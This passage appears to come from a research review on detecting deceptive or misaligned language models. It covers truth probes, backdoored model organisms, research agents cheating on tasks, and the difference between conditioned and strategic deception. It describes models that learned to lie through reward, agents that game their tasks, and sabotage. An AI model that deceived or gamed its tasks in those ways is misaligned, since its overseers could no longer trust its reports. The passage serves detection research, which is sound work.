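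Fine-tuned models may still share some of the mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts that make up an attention module, by how much they contributed to the misalignment direction. Three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model. A tester might therefore know where to look in a new model, even if the direction had changed.

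*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared models that lied because of instructions with one that had learned to lie because training rewarded it. Probes for truth had seemed to fail badly on deceptive answers, with an AUROC near zero, because their training data came only from contexts where the answer expected of the model was also the true one. Such a probe cannot distinguish "true" from "expected", so it ranks the answers backwards when the expected answer is a lie.

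Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the last layer, including on the model trained through rewards. An apparent difference between rewarded and instructed deception did not appear in other model families. This suggests that a behaviour that arises in a new way is not necessarily harder to detect, as long as the probe's training examples separate the behaviour from what usually accompanies it.

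### Model organisms as stand-ins

No one yet knows whether success on model organisms predicts success on behaviours that arise in ordinary training. A direct test would need many reliably labelled examples of such behaviours, which are hard to collect. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked for examples of AI research agents cheating on their tasks, but agents rarely cheated when told not to, and the cheating that did occur was of only a few types. The final test set had 41 natural cases and 128 in which the researchers had inserted the cheating.

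Model organisms are useful partly because researchers know which behaviour they planted, so they can measure how often a detector misses it. There is also some reason to expect the results to generalise, since models trained on different harmful data share some of the heads involved.

The main objection to assuming that a detector will carry over to new cases is that narrow training leaves traces that make a behaviour unusually easy to find. But *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training can also make a behaviour harder to detect. Across 19 of the models trained by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

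In a second collection, they retrained 80 models that followed hidden decision rules. The original training had damaged the models' conversation and reasoning, and retraining on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of this damage. The models that recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. These correlations show that tests on a model organism may underestimate a detector's performance as well as overestimate it, though they don't prove that the damage made the models harder to read.

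Wang and colleagues suggest making model organisms more realistic by moving their weights part of the way back towards the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A q of 1 keeps the full effect of training, and a q of 0 removes it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each detector on models trained in several ways, with the behaviour equally strong in all of them.

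In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish deception as a conditioned response, such as an opossum playing dead, from strategic deception, which aims to change what someone believes, such as a poker player bluffing. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. A detector that works on this model might not work on one that deceives strategically, and the reverse is also possible. Smith and colleagues consider this the most serious problem, and better training would not solve it.

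To tell strategic deception from simple deception, researchers can change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This is difficult because a new prompt may change the model's own beliefs or lead it to play a role. Using natural examples avoids artificial training, but Smith and colleagues warn that these are often at least as hard to label because the model's behaviour has more possible explanations. They object that nobody can currently check whether detectors built on simple deception also work on strategic deception.

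They also consider the broader target of detecting when a model says something it believes to be false. Such statements are much easier to elicit than strategic deception, and *Telling FIBS* shows that probes trained on falsehoods can detect sabotage. But labelling the statements still requires knowing what the model believes, because training a model to give a false answer may teach it either to lie or to believe the answer.
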